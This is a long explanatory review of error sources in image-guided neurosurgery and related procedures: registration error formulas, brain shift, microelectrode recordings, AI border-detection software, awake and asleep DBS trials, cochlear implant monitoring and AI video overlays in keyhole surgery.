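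*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by FDA scientists, defines a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the user. A streak across a CT image is obviously an artefact, but an invented loop of bowel may be impossible to spot without a reference image. Cepeda and colleagues map the network's confidence at each point, but the map's correlation with the actual error was only 0.20. They acknowledge that the map cannot detect a false structure that looks normal and stays the same when the program flips or rotates the input.

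Synthetic CT is a CT-like image that a network generates from another scan, usually an MRI. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2026) explains its main use, calculating radiation doses without a separate CT scan. Synthetic CT could also help with navigation, because software can match a real CT of the patient's head with a synthetic one more easily than with an MRI.

However, the training can build in an alignment error. The network learns from pairs of real MRI and CT scans that a registration program has first aligned. If that program tends to leave the skull 1 mm too far forward, the network learns to draw it there, because that gives the best training score. If the errors vary from pair to pair, the network learns a blurred edge instead. Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026), in *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*, studied this in 1,784 patients from six centres,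 using two registration programs. Networks scored better when the same program had aligned both the training and the test images. A good score can therefore come partly from copying the program's errors.

In an operating room, this could make the edges of the real and synthetic skulls line up on the screen while the target, which the surgeon marked on the original MRI, is still displaced. Boussot and colleagues point out that training methods which produce sharper images do not solve this problem, because they learn from the same misaligned pairs.

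### Predicting the error at the target

The error that matters to the patient is the target registration error (TRE), the distance between where the system places the target and where it really is. Surgeons usually cannot measure it, because the target is deep inside the brain. For registration with markers, Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived an approximation:

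TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

- TRE² is the average squared error at the target, over many imagined repeats of the registration.
- FLE is the fiducial localisation error, the typical (root mean square) distance between where a marker really is and where the system records it. A fiducial is a marker.
- N is the number of markers.
- d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the target to the three principal axes of the marker arrangement. These are three perpendicular lines through its centre, along the directions in which the markers are most and least spread out.
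- f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the root mean square distances of the markers from the same three axes.

The first part, FLE²/N, is the error at the centre of the markers, and it shrinks as markers are added because their errors partly cancel. The part in square brackets accounts for rotation. A slight error in the angle shifts the target more the farther it is from the centre, so the markers should surround the target as fully as possible.

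With an FLE of 1.0 mm, six markers and a d/f of 0.5 on each axis, the bracket is 1 + ⅓ × 0.75 = 1.25. TRE² is then 1.25/6 = 0.21, and TRE is about 0.46 mm. These inputs are illustrative, and an FLE of 1.0 mm is optimistic if the surgeon relies on anatomical landmarks. *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery* found localization errors in 12 patients of 0.5–2.0 mm on the images and 1.6–3.0 mm on the patient. Together these give an FLE of about 1.7–3.6 mm, which would raise the TRE in the example to 0.8–1.6 mm.

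### Why the fit error on the screen does not show this

After registration, navigation systems commonly display the fiducial registration error (FRE), which measures how closely the markers on the head line up with those on the scan. It is the only error the team can measure during registration, according to *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, so it can be mistaken for the accuracy of the system.

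The average size of the FRE depends only on the FLE and the number of markers, N, not on the target's position or the markers' layout. MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, teaching notes on computer-assisted surgery, gives the formula as FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE². The table applies both formulas to invented arrangements with an FLE of 1.0 mm.

| Markers | d/f on each axis | Typical fit error on screen (FRE) | Typical error at target (TRE) |
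| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.58 mm | 0.65 mm |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.82 mm | 0.46 mm |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.91 mm | 0.32 mm |
| 6, clustered far from the target | 2 | 0.82 mm | 0.91 mm |

Adding markers raises the registration error displayed on the screen but improves the true accuracy. Clustering the markers doubles the error at the target without changing the displayed error.

The fit error (FRE) also doesn't show which patients have a bad registration. The software moves the whole head image to fit the markers as well as it can. The fit absorbs any part of the marker errors that resembles a movement of the whole head, and that part becomes error at the target. The FRE measures only what remains. For example, if the scalp and every marker glued to it slide back 2 mm, the fit is perfect but the target is 2 mm off. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration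 error are uncorrelated*, concluded that how well the markers fit gives no information about the true accuracy for that patient, and that surgeons should stop using it to judge accuracy. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer had already found that registration is generally least accurate near the markers that fit best.

A very large FRE can still reveal a mistake, such as two markers matched in the wrong order. The TRE formula assumes that marker errors are random and independent, which is not true when the scalp slides. *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* notes that the formula's predictions have correlated poorly with the actual TRE in clinical practice.

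### An illustrative error budget

Registration is only one source of error. If the errors from each source are independent, the square of the total error is the sum of their squares. The budget below uses the 0.46 mm registration error from the example and invented values for the other sources.

| Source | Error | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | 0.46 mm | 0.21 |
| Planning (choosing the point on the scan) | 1.0 mm | 1.00 |
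| Brain shift | 1.0 mm | 1.00 |
| Mechanics (frame, guide and lead) | 0.7 mm | 0.49 |
| Total | 1.64 mm | 2.70 |

The total is a root mean square, so individual errors will be larger or smaller. If the errors follow a Gaussian bell curve and are equally large in all directions, about 22% of placements miss by more than 2 mm, a commonly quoted tolerance.

Perfect registration would reduce that share only to about 19%, while halving the brain shift would reduce it to about 10%. This is consistent with the 18-patient comparison, in which the two frameless methods had registration errors below 0.4 and 0.5 mm but the leads still ended up 1.7 to 1.9 mm from the target.

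Brain shift does not fit the Gaussian assumption. The brain mostly moves backwards, because the patient lies face up and air collects at the front. The shift also grows during the operation and differs greatly between patients. Suppose that the brain does not move at all in four patients out of five and moves 2.24 mm in the fifth. The root mean square shift is still 1.0 mm, and about 21% of placements still miss by more than 2 mm. But that 21% is an average of a risk of about 7% for patients whose brain did not move and 75% for those whose brain did. A scan during surgery could show which patients' brains have moved.

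Real placements include more large misses than a Gaussian distribution predicts. In the series of 226 STN electrodes described earlier, 12% were more than 3 mm off. If the errors were Gaussian with the same median, only about 4% would be. Brain shift and plain mistakes may each explain some of the difference.

### How far the brain moves

The brain shifts slightly inside the closed skull when a person changes position. *Full-field MRI measurements of in-vivo positional brain shift* compared scans of 11 young adults lying face down and face up, and found that structures relevant to surgery moved by 0.52 to 0.77 mm. Scanning patients in the position used for surgery avoids most of this shift.

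The brain shifts during surgery as fluid escapes and air enters, which adds to the error. According to *Comparison of dural puncture and dural incision in deep brain stimulation surgery*, the shift is thought to begin as soon as the surgeon opens the skull and the membrane beneath it, peak at the end of the operation and resolve over days to weeks. *MER and increased operative time are not risk factors* cites earlier measurements of 0.3 to 7.4 mm at the brain's surface and up to 4 mm in deep structures. The shift is much larger in tumour surgery, at up to 25 mm at the surface according to Cepeda and colleagues.

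*Brain Shift and Pneumocephalus Assessment During Frame-Based Deep Brain Stimulation Implantation* (Matias, Frizon and colleagues, 2018) tracked brain movement in 20 patients who received DBS leads inside an MRI suite. The median volume of air in the skull was only 0.6 mL, but one patient had 32 mL. After the surgeon had drilled holes on both sides, deep landmarks had moved more in patients with more air (a correlation of 0.61), but there was no clear relationship after the first hole alone.

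Two studies suggest that the second lead is at greater risk of error. *Factors affecting targeting accuracy in minimally invasive twist drill deep brain stimulation* (Mostofi, Scott and colleagues, 2025) analysed 171 leads in 86 patients. The leads passed the target at a mean distance of 1.4 mm, and the error was about 0.3 mm larger on the second side. *Lead-Shift Error and Pneumocephalus in Awake, Robotic Deep Brain Stimulation Patients* (Rajendran, Bhenderu and colleagues) also found larger errors on the second side in 76 patients, but the surgeons always began on the left, so the cause could be the side rather than the order. The surgeons in the Mostofi study started on the right in 32 patients, which makes its result more convincing as evidence that the order matters.

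Neither study found that more air meant a larger placement error. Mostofi and colleagues' patients had only about 1 mL of air on average, too little to test the idea properly, but Rajendran and colleagues' patients had about 19 mL. Total volume may be a poor measure because it leaves out where the air is and when it entered.

It is also unclear how much brain shift harms patients with Parkinson's disease. In *Indirect Targeting of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Guided by Stereotactic Computed Tomography*, improvement in movement did not depend on the volume of air, although only one patient had more than 35 mL. The direction of the displacement may partly explain this. Mostofi and colleagues' leads lay on average 0.6 mm behind the target and 0.3 mm towards the midline, away from the internal capsule. Brain shift may do more harm at targets nearer the front of the brain, because they move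 further.

### What a scan during surgery adds

A scan in the operating room lets the surgeon correct a lead before closing, as Ziechmann and colleagues did in more than a fifth of their patients. It is also a reasonable guide to where the lead will be a day or two later. *Intraoperative 3D fluoroscopy accurately predicts final electrode position* compared 3D X-ray images from the operating room with CT scans taken up to 48 hours after surgery. In the 61 patients with air measurements, air volume fell by about a quarter between the two scans, but the decrease did not correlate with the distance between the two recorded tip positions.

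An electrode's position can change over longer periods. *Postoperative curving and upward displacement of deep brain stimulation electrodes* followed 14 patients who had an average of 17 mL of air in the skull straight after surgery, which had pushed the frontal cortex backwards. By the follow-up scan, an average of 16 months later, the cortex had returned to its place and electrodes had curved and moved upwards.

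An early scan can also show an error that doesn't exist. CT shows the lead and the skull clearly but not the STN, so the software takes the position of the nucleus from the earlier MRI. If the brain has sagged and carried the lead with it, the lead appears to be outside the nucleus, even though the nucleus has moved too. *Deep brain stimulation intraoperative imaging false errors* (Paramanandam, Alugolu and colleagues, 2024) describes two patients in whom this happened. Both had air in the skull, and automatic electrode-detection software located their leads outside the STN on the first CT. MRI scans two weeks later showed the leads inside the nucleus, and both patients had improved. Moving the leads because of the first scan would have meant another, unnecessary pass through the brain.

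### Checks that reveal a wrong or outdated alignment

Before the first incision, the team should check how well the scans match near the target in all three viewing planes, using the walls of the fluid-filled ventricles and the commissures as landmarks, because a good match at the skull does not guarantee a good match at the target. If the software used a synthetic image, this check should use the original MRI instead. The team can also rerun the alignment from a different starting position. If the two results clearly differ, at least one is wrong.

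The surgeon checks the match between scan and head by touching landmarks not used in the registration and seeing whether the pointer appears on them on the screen. Markers used in the registration tend to look right even when the target is wrong. Repeating the check on one fixed point of the skull later in the operation shows whether someone has knocked the reference. In the 18-patient comparison, the bone-marker group was registered twice, before draping and after the surgeon had fixed the guide's base to the skull.

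A phantom tests the frame's mechanics. The surgeon sets the frame on a stand, runs a probe to the planned coordinates and checks whether it reaches them. This catches a wrongly set dial but can miss small faults. Mostofi and colleagues checked their paths this way and still found that one of their two supposedly identical frames gave errors about 0.4 mm larger than the other.

None of these checks can detect brain shift, because bone does not move with the brain. To detect it, the team needs a new image or a signal from the tissue. *The Advantage of Microelectrode Recording When Pneumocephalus Threatens the Precise Placement* describes a case in which recordings did not match the MRI plan. Even after a first correction, test stimulation reached the internal capsule at only 1.5 mA. The team moved the path again, for a total correction of 3.4 mm backwards and 2.9 mm towards the midline, and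 the threshold rose to 3.5 mA. A scan after surgery showed a large amount of air inside the skull. Martinez-Nunez, Wong and colleagues (2024) describe a similar mismatch in *Preventing Shift from Pneumocephalus During Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery*. They put the lead through a neighbouring channel and left the guide tube in place, because removing it could have let the brain move further.

Some errors only show up across many patients. A surgeon who sees one lead 0.6 mm behind its target has no reason to suspect a fault, but a mean error of 0.6 mm in the same direction across 171 leads points to a systematic cause. Mostofi and colleagues recommend that every DBS team routinely analyse its errors in this way, and their senior surgeon has since switched to a newer frame that is maintained more often.

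## Confirming where the electrode is during implantation

Once an electrode is in the brain, the team can check whether it is where they planned to put it. They can record nearby cells, which fire differently inside the STN than around it, apply current to see whether symptoms ease, or take a scan to locate the electrode. Any of these checks can be wrong, and correcting a lead may require another pass through the brain.

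### Recordings, test stimulation and scans

A microelectrode picks up the firing of nearby nerve cells and background noise from cells farther away. *Theta and beta power in the subthalamic nucleus responds to conflict* describes a typical arrangement. The surgeon lowers three microelectrodes, 2 mm apart, and records for ten seconds every 0.5 mm, from 10 mm above the target to 5–8 mm below it. The background noise usually gets louder when a tip enters the subthalamic nucleus and quieter when it leaves.

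The lower border of the subthalamic nucleus is harder to find than the upper one because the substantia nigra beneath it produces similar signals. According to *Wavelet Scattering-Based Classification of Subthalamic Nucleus and Substantia Nigra Microelectrode Recordings* (Mularczyk, 2026), cells in the substantia nigra typically fire more often, and the area between the two structures is quieter, but neither difference is reliable. Some patients have no noticeable gap. The optic tract lies below the substantia nigra, so a team that misses both borders could permanently damage the patient's sight.

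Local field potentials are the slower, combined activity of many cells. In Parkinson's disease, they often contain a strong beta rhythm of about 13–30 cycles a second. *Deep Brain Stimulation Can Differentiate Subregions of the Human Subthalamic Nucleus Area* used beta activity to identify the upper outer part of the STN, the usual target. But Mularczyk notes that standard microelectrode equipment filters out most of these slow signals.

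If the patient is awake, the team can also switch on a current and examine the effect. In the Zurich operations described in *Intraoperative Neurophysiologic Assessment in Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery*, the surgeon usually stimulated 2 mm below the upper edge of the STN and raised the current in 1 mA steps up to 4 mA. Meanwhile, a neurologist checked the patient's arms for rigidity, slowness and tremor. The best result was at least 75% of the patient's earlier improvement on levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, without side effects. If side effects appeared at 2 mA or less, the team considered the safety margin too narrow.

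In this test, the temporary relief from inserting the electrode can hide the current's effect, and some effects of stimulation appear only after the test has ended. Improvement that grows with the current is more likely to be caused by the stimulation.

A CT scan shows how far the lead is from the planned path, but not whether it is in the STN. Mularczyk points out that even the MRI used to locate the STN shows it only indirectly, by imaging an iron-rich structure that overlaps with it.

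### How software finds the borders of the STN

Software that reads microelectrode signals usually starts by removing interference and the effects of knocks to the electrode. Two automatic methods for this each removed 12–13% of the signal in *The Role of MER Processing Pipelines for STN Functional Identification* (Levi, Coelli and colleagues, 2025).

The program then reduces each recording to a few numbers, called features. Moran, Bar-Gad and colleagues used the normalised root mean square (NRMS) of five seconds of signal, which measures how loud the recording is:

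NRMS = √(average of x²) / baseline

Here x is the voltage at each instant, and the baseline is the root mean square voltage in quieter tissue higher up the track. Dividing by the baseline makes recordings from different electrodes comparable. Other features measure how much of the signal's power lies in each frequency band. Levi and colleagues used 22 features, including some for slow rhythms, which they calculated from how the fast signal's amplitude rises and falls.

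A program that judged each recording separately could mistake one noisy recording for a border. Valsky, Marmor-Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Stop! border ahead*, therefore used a hidden Markov model, which combines the features of each recording with information from earlier recordings along the track. Such a model treats the tip's true location (above, inside or below the STN) as a hidden state and updates the probability of each state after every recording.

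For example, with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the tip has already left the STN. If it is still inside, each 0.5 mm step has a 10% chance of taking it out, and it cannot re-enter. The next recording is four times as likely below the STN as inside it. That recording alone would suggest that the tip has left, but with the earlier recordings included, the probability is only 40%. A second recording like it raises the probability to 78%, and a third to 94%. If the second had looked like the STN again, the probability would have fallen to 18%. Waiting for more recordings delays detection, and by the third the tip is 1 mm deeper than at the first.

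Once the program has marked both borders on each track, it can propose where the lead should go. HaGuide, from the Israeli company Alpha Omega, suggests a track and a depth, which the surgeon can accept or ignore.

### How accurate the programs are

Valsky and colleagues developed their model on 58 tracks and tested it on 73 others. It located the exit from the subthalamic nucleus (STN) to within 1 mm in 94% of the test tracks, so it failed in about four. They also report an error of 0.04 ± 0.18 mm. That spread is too small to include the failures, so the figure probably covers only the successful tracks.

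*Semi-automated application for estimating subthalamic nucleus boundaries and optimal target selection* (Thompson, Oukal and colleagues, 2019) compared HaGuide with the decisions of surgical teams in 105 operations at three sites. The two agreed to within a millimetre on entry, exit and lead depth. But the comparison took place after the operations, so it cannot show whether the software would have changed a surgeon's decision or helped a patient. The study was also not fully independent, because two of its authors had worked on the 2017 model.

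The evidence from the operating room is better for a different target, the internal part of the globus pallidus, where surgeons place electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and dystonia. In *Real-time machine learning classification of pallidal borders during deep brain stimulation surgery* (2020), Valsky, Blackwell and colleagues trained a similar model on 116 tracks from 42 patients. They then tested it during new operations at three hospitals, where it did about as well as three electrophysiologists.

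Accuracies above 90% are common in this field. *Intraoperative Localization of STN During DBS Surgery Using a Data-Driven Model* reports 92% in 100 patients, and Levi and colleagues report 94.5% in 28. However, they shuffled the recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, apparently without keeping each patient's recordings in the same set. Recordings taken 1 mm apart in the same brain are very similar, so the program may do worse on a new patient.

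Mularczyk did keep each patient's recordings together, and attempted the harder task of separating the STN from the substantia nigra in 46 patients. The balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two structures, was 0.83–0.84. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because 1,440 of the 1,534 recordings came from the STN, so a program that labelled every recording "STN" would have been right 94% of the time. All the recordings came from one hospital, and the program did not use the history of the track, which might have improved the result.

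Outside teams have little shared data to check such claims against. Osowska, Szymański and Libionka (2026) released 6,646 recordings from 132 patients in *A Dataset of Microelectrode Recordings from Deep Brain Stimulation Procedures*, but their expert's labels do not include the STN.

The "correct" border is usually an expert's reading of the same signal the AI analyzes. A small test current can provide separate evidence. In *Microstimulation Is a Promising Approach in Achieving Better Lead Placement*, a study of 41 patients, the current silenced cells in the substantia nigra for a long time but could not silence cells in the STN in 84% of tracks.

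### Awake or asleep

The main reason to keep patients awake is to test stimulation. In the GALAXY trial, Holewijn, Verbaan and colleagues (2021) randomised 110 patients with Parkinson's disease to awake or asleep surgery (*General Anesthesia vs Local Anesthesia in Microelectrode Recording-Guided Deep-Brain Stimulation*). After six months, 29% of the awake group and 22% of the asleep group had had side effects on thinking, mood or behaviour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Movement scores improved by 27.3 points in the awake group and 25.3 in the asleep group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from an 8.1-point advantage for awake surgery to a 4.2-point advantage for asleep surgery, so a moderate benefit from staying awake is still possible. Asleep surgery was 26 minutes shorter, and patients found it less of a burden. *Cognitive and psychiatric outcomes in the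 GALAXY trial* (Holewijn, Zoon and colleagues, 2024) reports only small differences in memory, and each group did better on one test.

Both groups had microelectrode recordings, and NeurologyLive reports no difference in the number of tracks. GALAXY therefore supports operating without an awake examination, but it does not show that imaging can replace recordings.

*A Phase 2 Randomized Trial of Asleep versus Awake Subthalamic Nucleus* (2020) comes closer to answering that question. Surgeons used a robot and imaging in the operating room for every patient. Twenty patients were asleep and had no recordings, while nine were awake and had recordings and clinical testing. Movement improved by 52% in the asleep group and 47% in the awake group. But the trial was not designed to compare the groups, and with only nine awake patients, their true average improvement could be anywhere from 24% to 70%.

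Maroufi, Fallahi and colleagues (2025), in *Awake versus asleep deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, pooled 31 studies with 2,563 patients. Movement improved about equally whether or not the surgeons used recordings. Surgical complications were more common in asleep patients, while air in the skull and psychological problems were more common in awake patients. Many of the studies were not randomised, so the patient groups may have differed before surgery.

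The evidence on short-term safety is also unsettled. *Short-term 30-day adverse events following awake versus asleep deep brain stimulation* reports US registry data in which 2.3% of asleep patients and 0.7% of awake patients had complications within 30 days (p = 0.062). A threefold difference that narrowly misses significance is poor evidence that the two approaches are equally safe, although the paper describes the rates as comparable.

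A newer randomised trial, CHAMPION, compares sedation with general anaesthesia. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe the protocol in *Choice of anaesthesia in microelectrode recording-guided deep-brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease (CHAMPION)*, and the trial registry lists it as enrolling. Because CHAMPION also studies surgery guided by recordings, it will not show whether imaging alone is enough.

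In the Zurich series, CT alone would have given surgeons no reason to move most of the leads they repositioned. The leads ended up on average 0.87 mm from the intended path, and CT found that five of 202 were off by 2 mm or more. Yet the surgeons moved 65 leads, 59 because of test stimulation and six because of recordings. The most common correction was towards the midline, probably to keep current out of the internal capsule.

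The benefit of moving the electrodes is less clear. The response during surgery was better after 25 moves, about the same after 36 and worse after four. *Intraoperative Neurophysiologic Assessment in Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery* reports this as a net gain of 21 among 202 implanted electrodes, or one for every 9.6. But the surgeons mostly moved electrodes that had just done badly on a noisy test, and some of those would have done better on a second test without being moved. The response during surgery also did not correlate with movement scores six months later.

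Good imaging is probably enough for the average patient at an experienced hospital. The physiological checks matter most for the unusual patient whose brain has moved since the scan, or whose STN is not quite where the MRI shows it. Under anaesthesia, the team may still see muscles contract when current reaches the internal capsule, but the patient cannot report tingling, double vision or sudden sadness.

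### When the plan, the recording and the scan disagree

There does not seem to be a tested protocol for handling conflicting evidence. The steps below are based on the Zurich team's thresholds and the ways each check can fail.

1. Repeat the measurement. Record again at the same depth, compare the neighbouring microelectrodes, and consider whether the anaesthetic has weakened the signal. Repeat any test stimulation without telling the patient when the current is on. A program's reading of the same recording does not count as a second measurement, because interference can mislead both the program and the expert.
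2. Check the alignment. Read the frame settings again, repeat the alignment checks from before the first incision and, if possible, scan the head. If the electrode is off the planned path, the cause is probably mechanical. If it is on the path but the signals are wrong, the brain may have moved or the plan may be at fault.
3. Move the electrode if the repeated tests still show no typical STN activity, little relief, or side effects at 2 mA or less. The Zurich team also corrected any lead that CT showed to be 2 mm or more to the side of its intended path. Try a different depth first if that could solve the problem, because it does not need a new track.
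4. Accept the position if recordings and stimulation are both good and only the scan looks wrong, especially if there is air in the skull. This was the situation of the two patients described earlier whose leads only appeared to be outside the STN. An MRI some weeks later can settle the question.
5. Stop if the patient becomes weak, drowsy or confused, since any of these can mean bleeding. Stopping is also reasonable if a second track leaves the conflict unexplained, because the team can take new scans and operate another day.

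The bleeding risk of one more track is hard to estimate. In Zurich, 25 of the 65 corrections changed only the depth, while the other 40 moved the electrode sideways, generally to a parallel track 2 mm away. Four of the 101 patients had bleeding inside the skull, one of them with symptoms. Patients with more stimulation sites did not have significantly more complications, but this analysis combined bleeding with infections, hardware failures and other problems, and several sites can lie on one track, so it does not show that extra tracks are safe. Each site also added about 26 minutes to the operation. A new track is much easier to justify when stimulation at only 1.5 mA makes the face contract than when the stretch of STN activity is slightly shorter than expected.

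### Cochlear implants

Surgeons who place cochlear implants also have to steer an electrode they cannot see. They slide a thin, flexible row of contacts into the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing, where it stimulates the auditory nerve. Many patients can still hear low-pitched sounds, and keeping that hearing helps them follow speech in noisy places. The electrode can destroy this hearing by damaging the membranes inside the cochlea.

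Electrocochleography can warn of this during insertion. The team plays a sound into the ear and records the cochlea's electrical response, often through the implant itself. *Manual Insertion of Cochlear Implant Electrodes Versus Robot-Assisted Insertion* notes that the response drops when the electrode lifts the basilar membrane, on which the sensory cells sit. The surgeon can then pause, slow down, pull back slightly or change the angle.

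*Clinical experiences with intraoperative electrocochleography in cochlear implant recipients* (Buechner, Bardt and colleagues, 2022) describes 47 adults whose surgeons adjusted the insertion when the cochlea's electrical response to sound dropped. As the electrode advanced, the response grew in some patients, fluctuated in others and disappeared in others. A drop does not always mean damage, because the tip may have moved past the cells that produce the strongest response. Since all 47 patients had the monitoring, the study cannot show how much hearing the monitoring saved.

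Robots can help control insertion speed, because it is difficult to push an electrode slowly and evenly by hand. Kashani, Henslee and colleagues (2024) argue for a consistent, controlled speed in *Robotic assistance during cochlear implantation*. In *Robotic‐Assisted Electrode Array Insertion Improves Stability of Acoustic Hearing Thresholds* (Khan, Scheperle and colleagues, 2026), surgeons inserted the electrode with a motorised device called iotaSOFT in 29 adults and by hand in 60. Low-pitched hearing later worsened by more than 10 decibels in 7% of the robotic group and 37% of the manual group.

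That is a large difference, but the study compared two cohorts and does not appear to have randomised patients. If the robotic operations were more recent, those patients had less time to lose hearing. One of the study's authors also co-wrote the Kashani paper with an employee of iotaMotion, which makes the device.

In *Robot-Assisted Electrode Insertion in Cochlear Implantation Controlled by Intraoperative Electrocochleography*, Gawęcki, Balcerowiak and colleagues (2022) combined a robot with monitoring of the ear's response, but in only two adults. The surgeon steers that robot, RobOtol, so a person still has to notice a drop in the response and react to it. A robot that slowed down by itself would react faster, but it would have to distinguish a drop caused by a lifted membrane from one caused by the tip harmlessly moving on. None of these human studies appears to have tested such a robot.

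## Interpreting live video and tissue for the surgeon

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon watches the operation on video from a camera inside the body. Software can analyse the same video and mark the anatomy on it. Since the surgeon can already see the tissue, the marks are useful only if they help the surgeon recognise something easy to miss or mistake.

In gallbladder removal, most serious injuries happen because the surgeon misidentifies the anatomy. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and sometimes cuts the main duct instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which visual misperception was the main cause of 97%. Major injuries occur in about 0.15–0.36% of operations.

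### Safe zones and the critical view in gallbladder surgery

GoNoGoNet is a neural network that colours the areas where a surgeon can safely dissect ("Go") and those where dissection could injure a duct or vessel ("No-Go"). *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that the network's developers took ten frames from each of 290 videos. Three expert surgeons marked the zones on each frame, and a fourth reviewed their marks. The Go zone is close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone is deeper, towards the liver's main ducts and vessels.

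In the developers' own tests, the network's Dice coefficient was 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone. In a later test on new cases from elsewhere, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.80, and the network found only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. Its accuracy was still 92%, probably because most of each picture belongs to neither zone. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that one version of a network from Protserov and colleagues found 82% of the safe area, but more than half of what it marked as safe lay outside the experts' zone. This error is more dangerous than missing part of the safe area, because it could encourage a surgeon to cut where the experts would not.

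Researchers also ran GoNoGoNet on old videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Instruments touched tissue outside the Go zone more often in the injury cases, so the zones reflect risk to some extent. But some of the movements that caused the injuries were inside the Go zone.

Other models assess the critical view of safety, a check that surgeons make before cutting. The surgeon must have cleared the triangle of tissue between the gallbladder, the bile duct and the liver, separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirmed that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. An early model, DeepCVS, had a balanced accuracy of 71% on these three criteria. The developers of a later network tested it live in 40 planned operations. It agreed with the surgeon in 33 of the 34 cases where the surgeon reported a complete view and in all six where the surgeon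 did not. With only six incomplete cases, the network's true success rate on such cases could be as low as about 54%.

### From camera frame to outline

*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a London team's live system for pituitary surgery in unusual detail. Surgeons reach the pituitary gland through the nose and open the bone over the sella, the hollow in the base of the skull where the gland sits. The two carotid arteries run beside the sella, and cutting one can be fatal. The team built a network to outline the sella and the arteries on the video.

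The team chose 2,157 frames from operations on 110 patients. Two trainee neurosurgeons marked the structures in them, and a senior surgeon spot-checked their markings. The team trained the network on 97 of the patients and tested it on the other 13. It scored a Dice coefficient of 0.86 for the sella but only 0.22 for the carotid arteries, where it found just 14% of the area that the trainees had marked. The arteries often lie hidden under bone, which leaves few visual cues for a network or a trainee.

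During surgery, a computer in the operating room copies the video at 24 frames a second. For each frame, the network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to each structure, and the software draws an outline around the likely pixels. The outline is ready 50–100 ms after the computer captures the frame, and the camera and monitor add further delay.

The surgeon operates from the usual screen, and the outlines appear on a second monitor only when someone presses a foot pedal. Another pedal shows a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%", which the software smooths over time so that it doesn't flicker. The score is the average probability across the pixels inside the outline. An artery the network has missed completely does not affect the score, so a high score does not mean that the network has outlined every structure.

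The system worked in six of eight operations and failed to start in the other two. In the first operation, it marked part of a carotid artery, which surgeons must avoid, as sella, where they open the bone. The team added carotid outlines and more training data between operations, and the errors became less frequent, but the carotid outlines were still only partly correct in the sixth patient, who had already had two operations. There were no surgical complications, but one surgeon led every operation and the team used the system for training rather than to guide decisions. The team retrained the network on all 110 patients before using it in surgery, so the scores above come from an earlier version.

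### How delay and averaged labels misplace a boundary

Software can handle the delay by holding each frame until its outline is ready, which keeps the two aligned but delays the whole picture. It can also draw the outline on the newest frame, so that only the outline is late. The London system seems to hold frames, since surgeons in one operation noticed a lag between the two monitors.

Suppose, for illustration, that tissue moves across the view at 20 mm a second as the surgeon pulls on it. An outline that lags by 100 ms would then be 2 mm out of place. Smoothing can add to this error. If the software averages the outlines from the last five frames, at 24 frames a second, the outline lags by two more frames, which adds 83 ms, or 1.7 mm. This added error remains even if the software delays the video until the outline is ready. A surgeon can avoid most of the error by keeping the camera and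 tissue still while reading the overlay.

Published speeds often leave out part of the delay. *Artificial Intelligence in Esophagectomy* found that "real-time" usually meant that a model could process recorded video fast enough, not that anyone had used it during surgery. A system can also display 30 frames a second and still show each one late, so the frame rate doesn't measure the delay. *Toward ubiquitous surgical assistance services via private 5G infrastructure* cites delay limits of 320–400 ms for surgical applications with direct feedback and about 100 ms for remotely controlled instruments. Users can work within those limits, but an outline next to an artery needs a much shorter delay than 320 ms, because tissue moving at 20 mm a second travels 6.4 mm in that time.

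The labels can misplace a boundary even when nothing moves. In another invented example, four experts mark where the safe zone ends near a tube-shaped structure. Two think it is the cystic duct and draw the line 3 mm beyond it. The other two think it is the main bile duct and draw the line 3 mm short of it. The average of the four lines runs through the duct, where none of the experts would have put it. A network trained on all four sets of labels would give the disputed strip about a 50% probability of being safe, and tiny changes in the image could make the outline jump from one side of the duct to the other.

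Experts disagree about the outlines of small structures. In one study that Cosma and colleagues review, two people's outlines of the cystic duct and artery had a Dice coefficient of about 0.82, and the software scored about 0.79 against the reference. Because the software's score is already close to the agreement between people, a higher score against such labels would mean little. Cosma and colleagues recommend that several experts label each case independently and that developers report how often they disagreed. Where a boundary is uncertain, a blurred or dashed line would show this more accurately than a sharp one.

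### Three-dimensional models over the video

Some systems overlay a model made from the patient's scans instead of interpreting the video directly. TESSA, from the British company Smith+Nephew, does this in arthroscopy (keyhole surgery inside a joint). According to *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026), cloud-based AI turns an MRI or CT scan into a 3D model of the joint, and the system overlays the model on the live video.

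The FDA classified TESSA on 6 July 2026 through the De Novo route, which is for new types of moderate-risk device. TESSA is permitted only for adults having a first reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee, where it helps the surgeon place the tunnel in the thigh bone that will hold the new ligament. Ortho Spine News' *Smith+Nephew advances spatial surgery with first US procedures* (2026) reported the first US operations on 3 December, and Smith+Nephew plans a broader launch in 2027.

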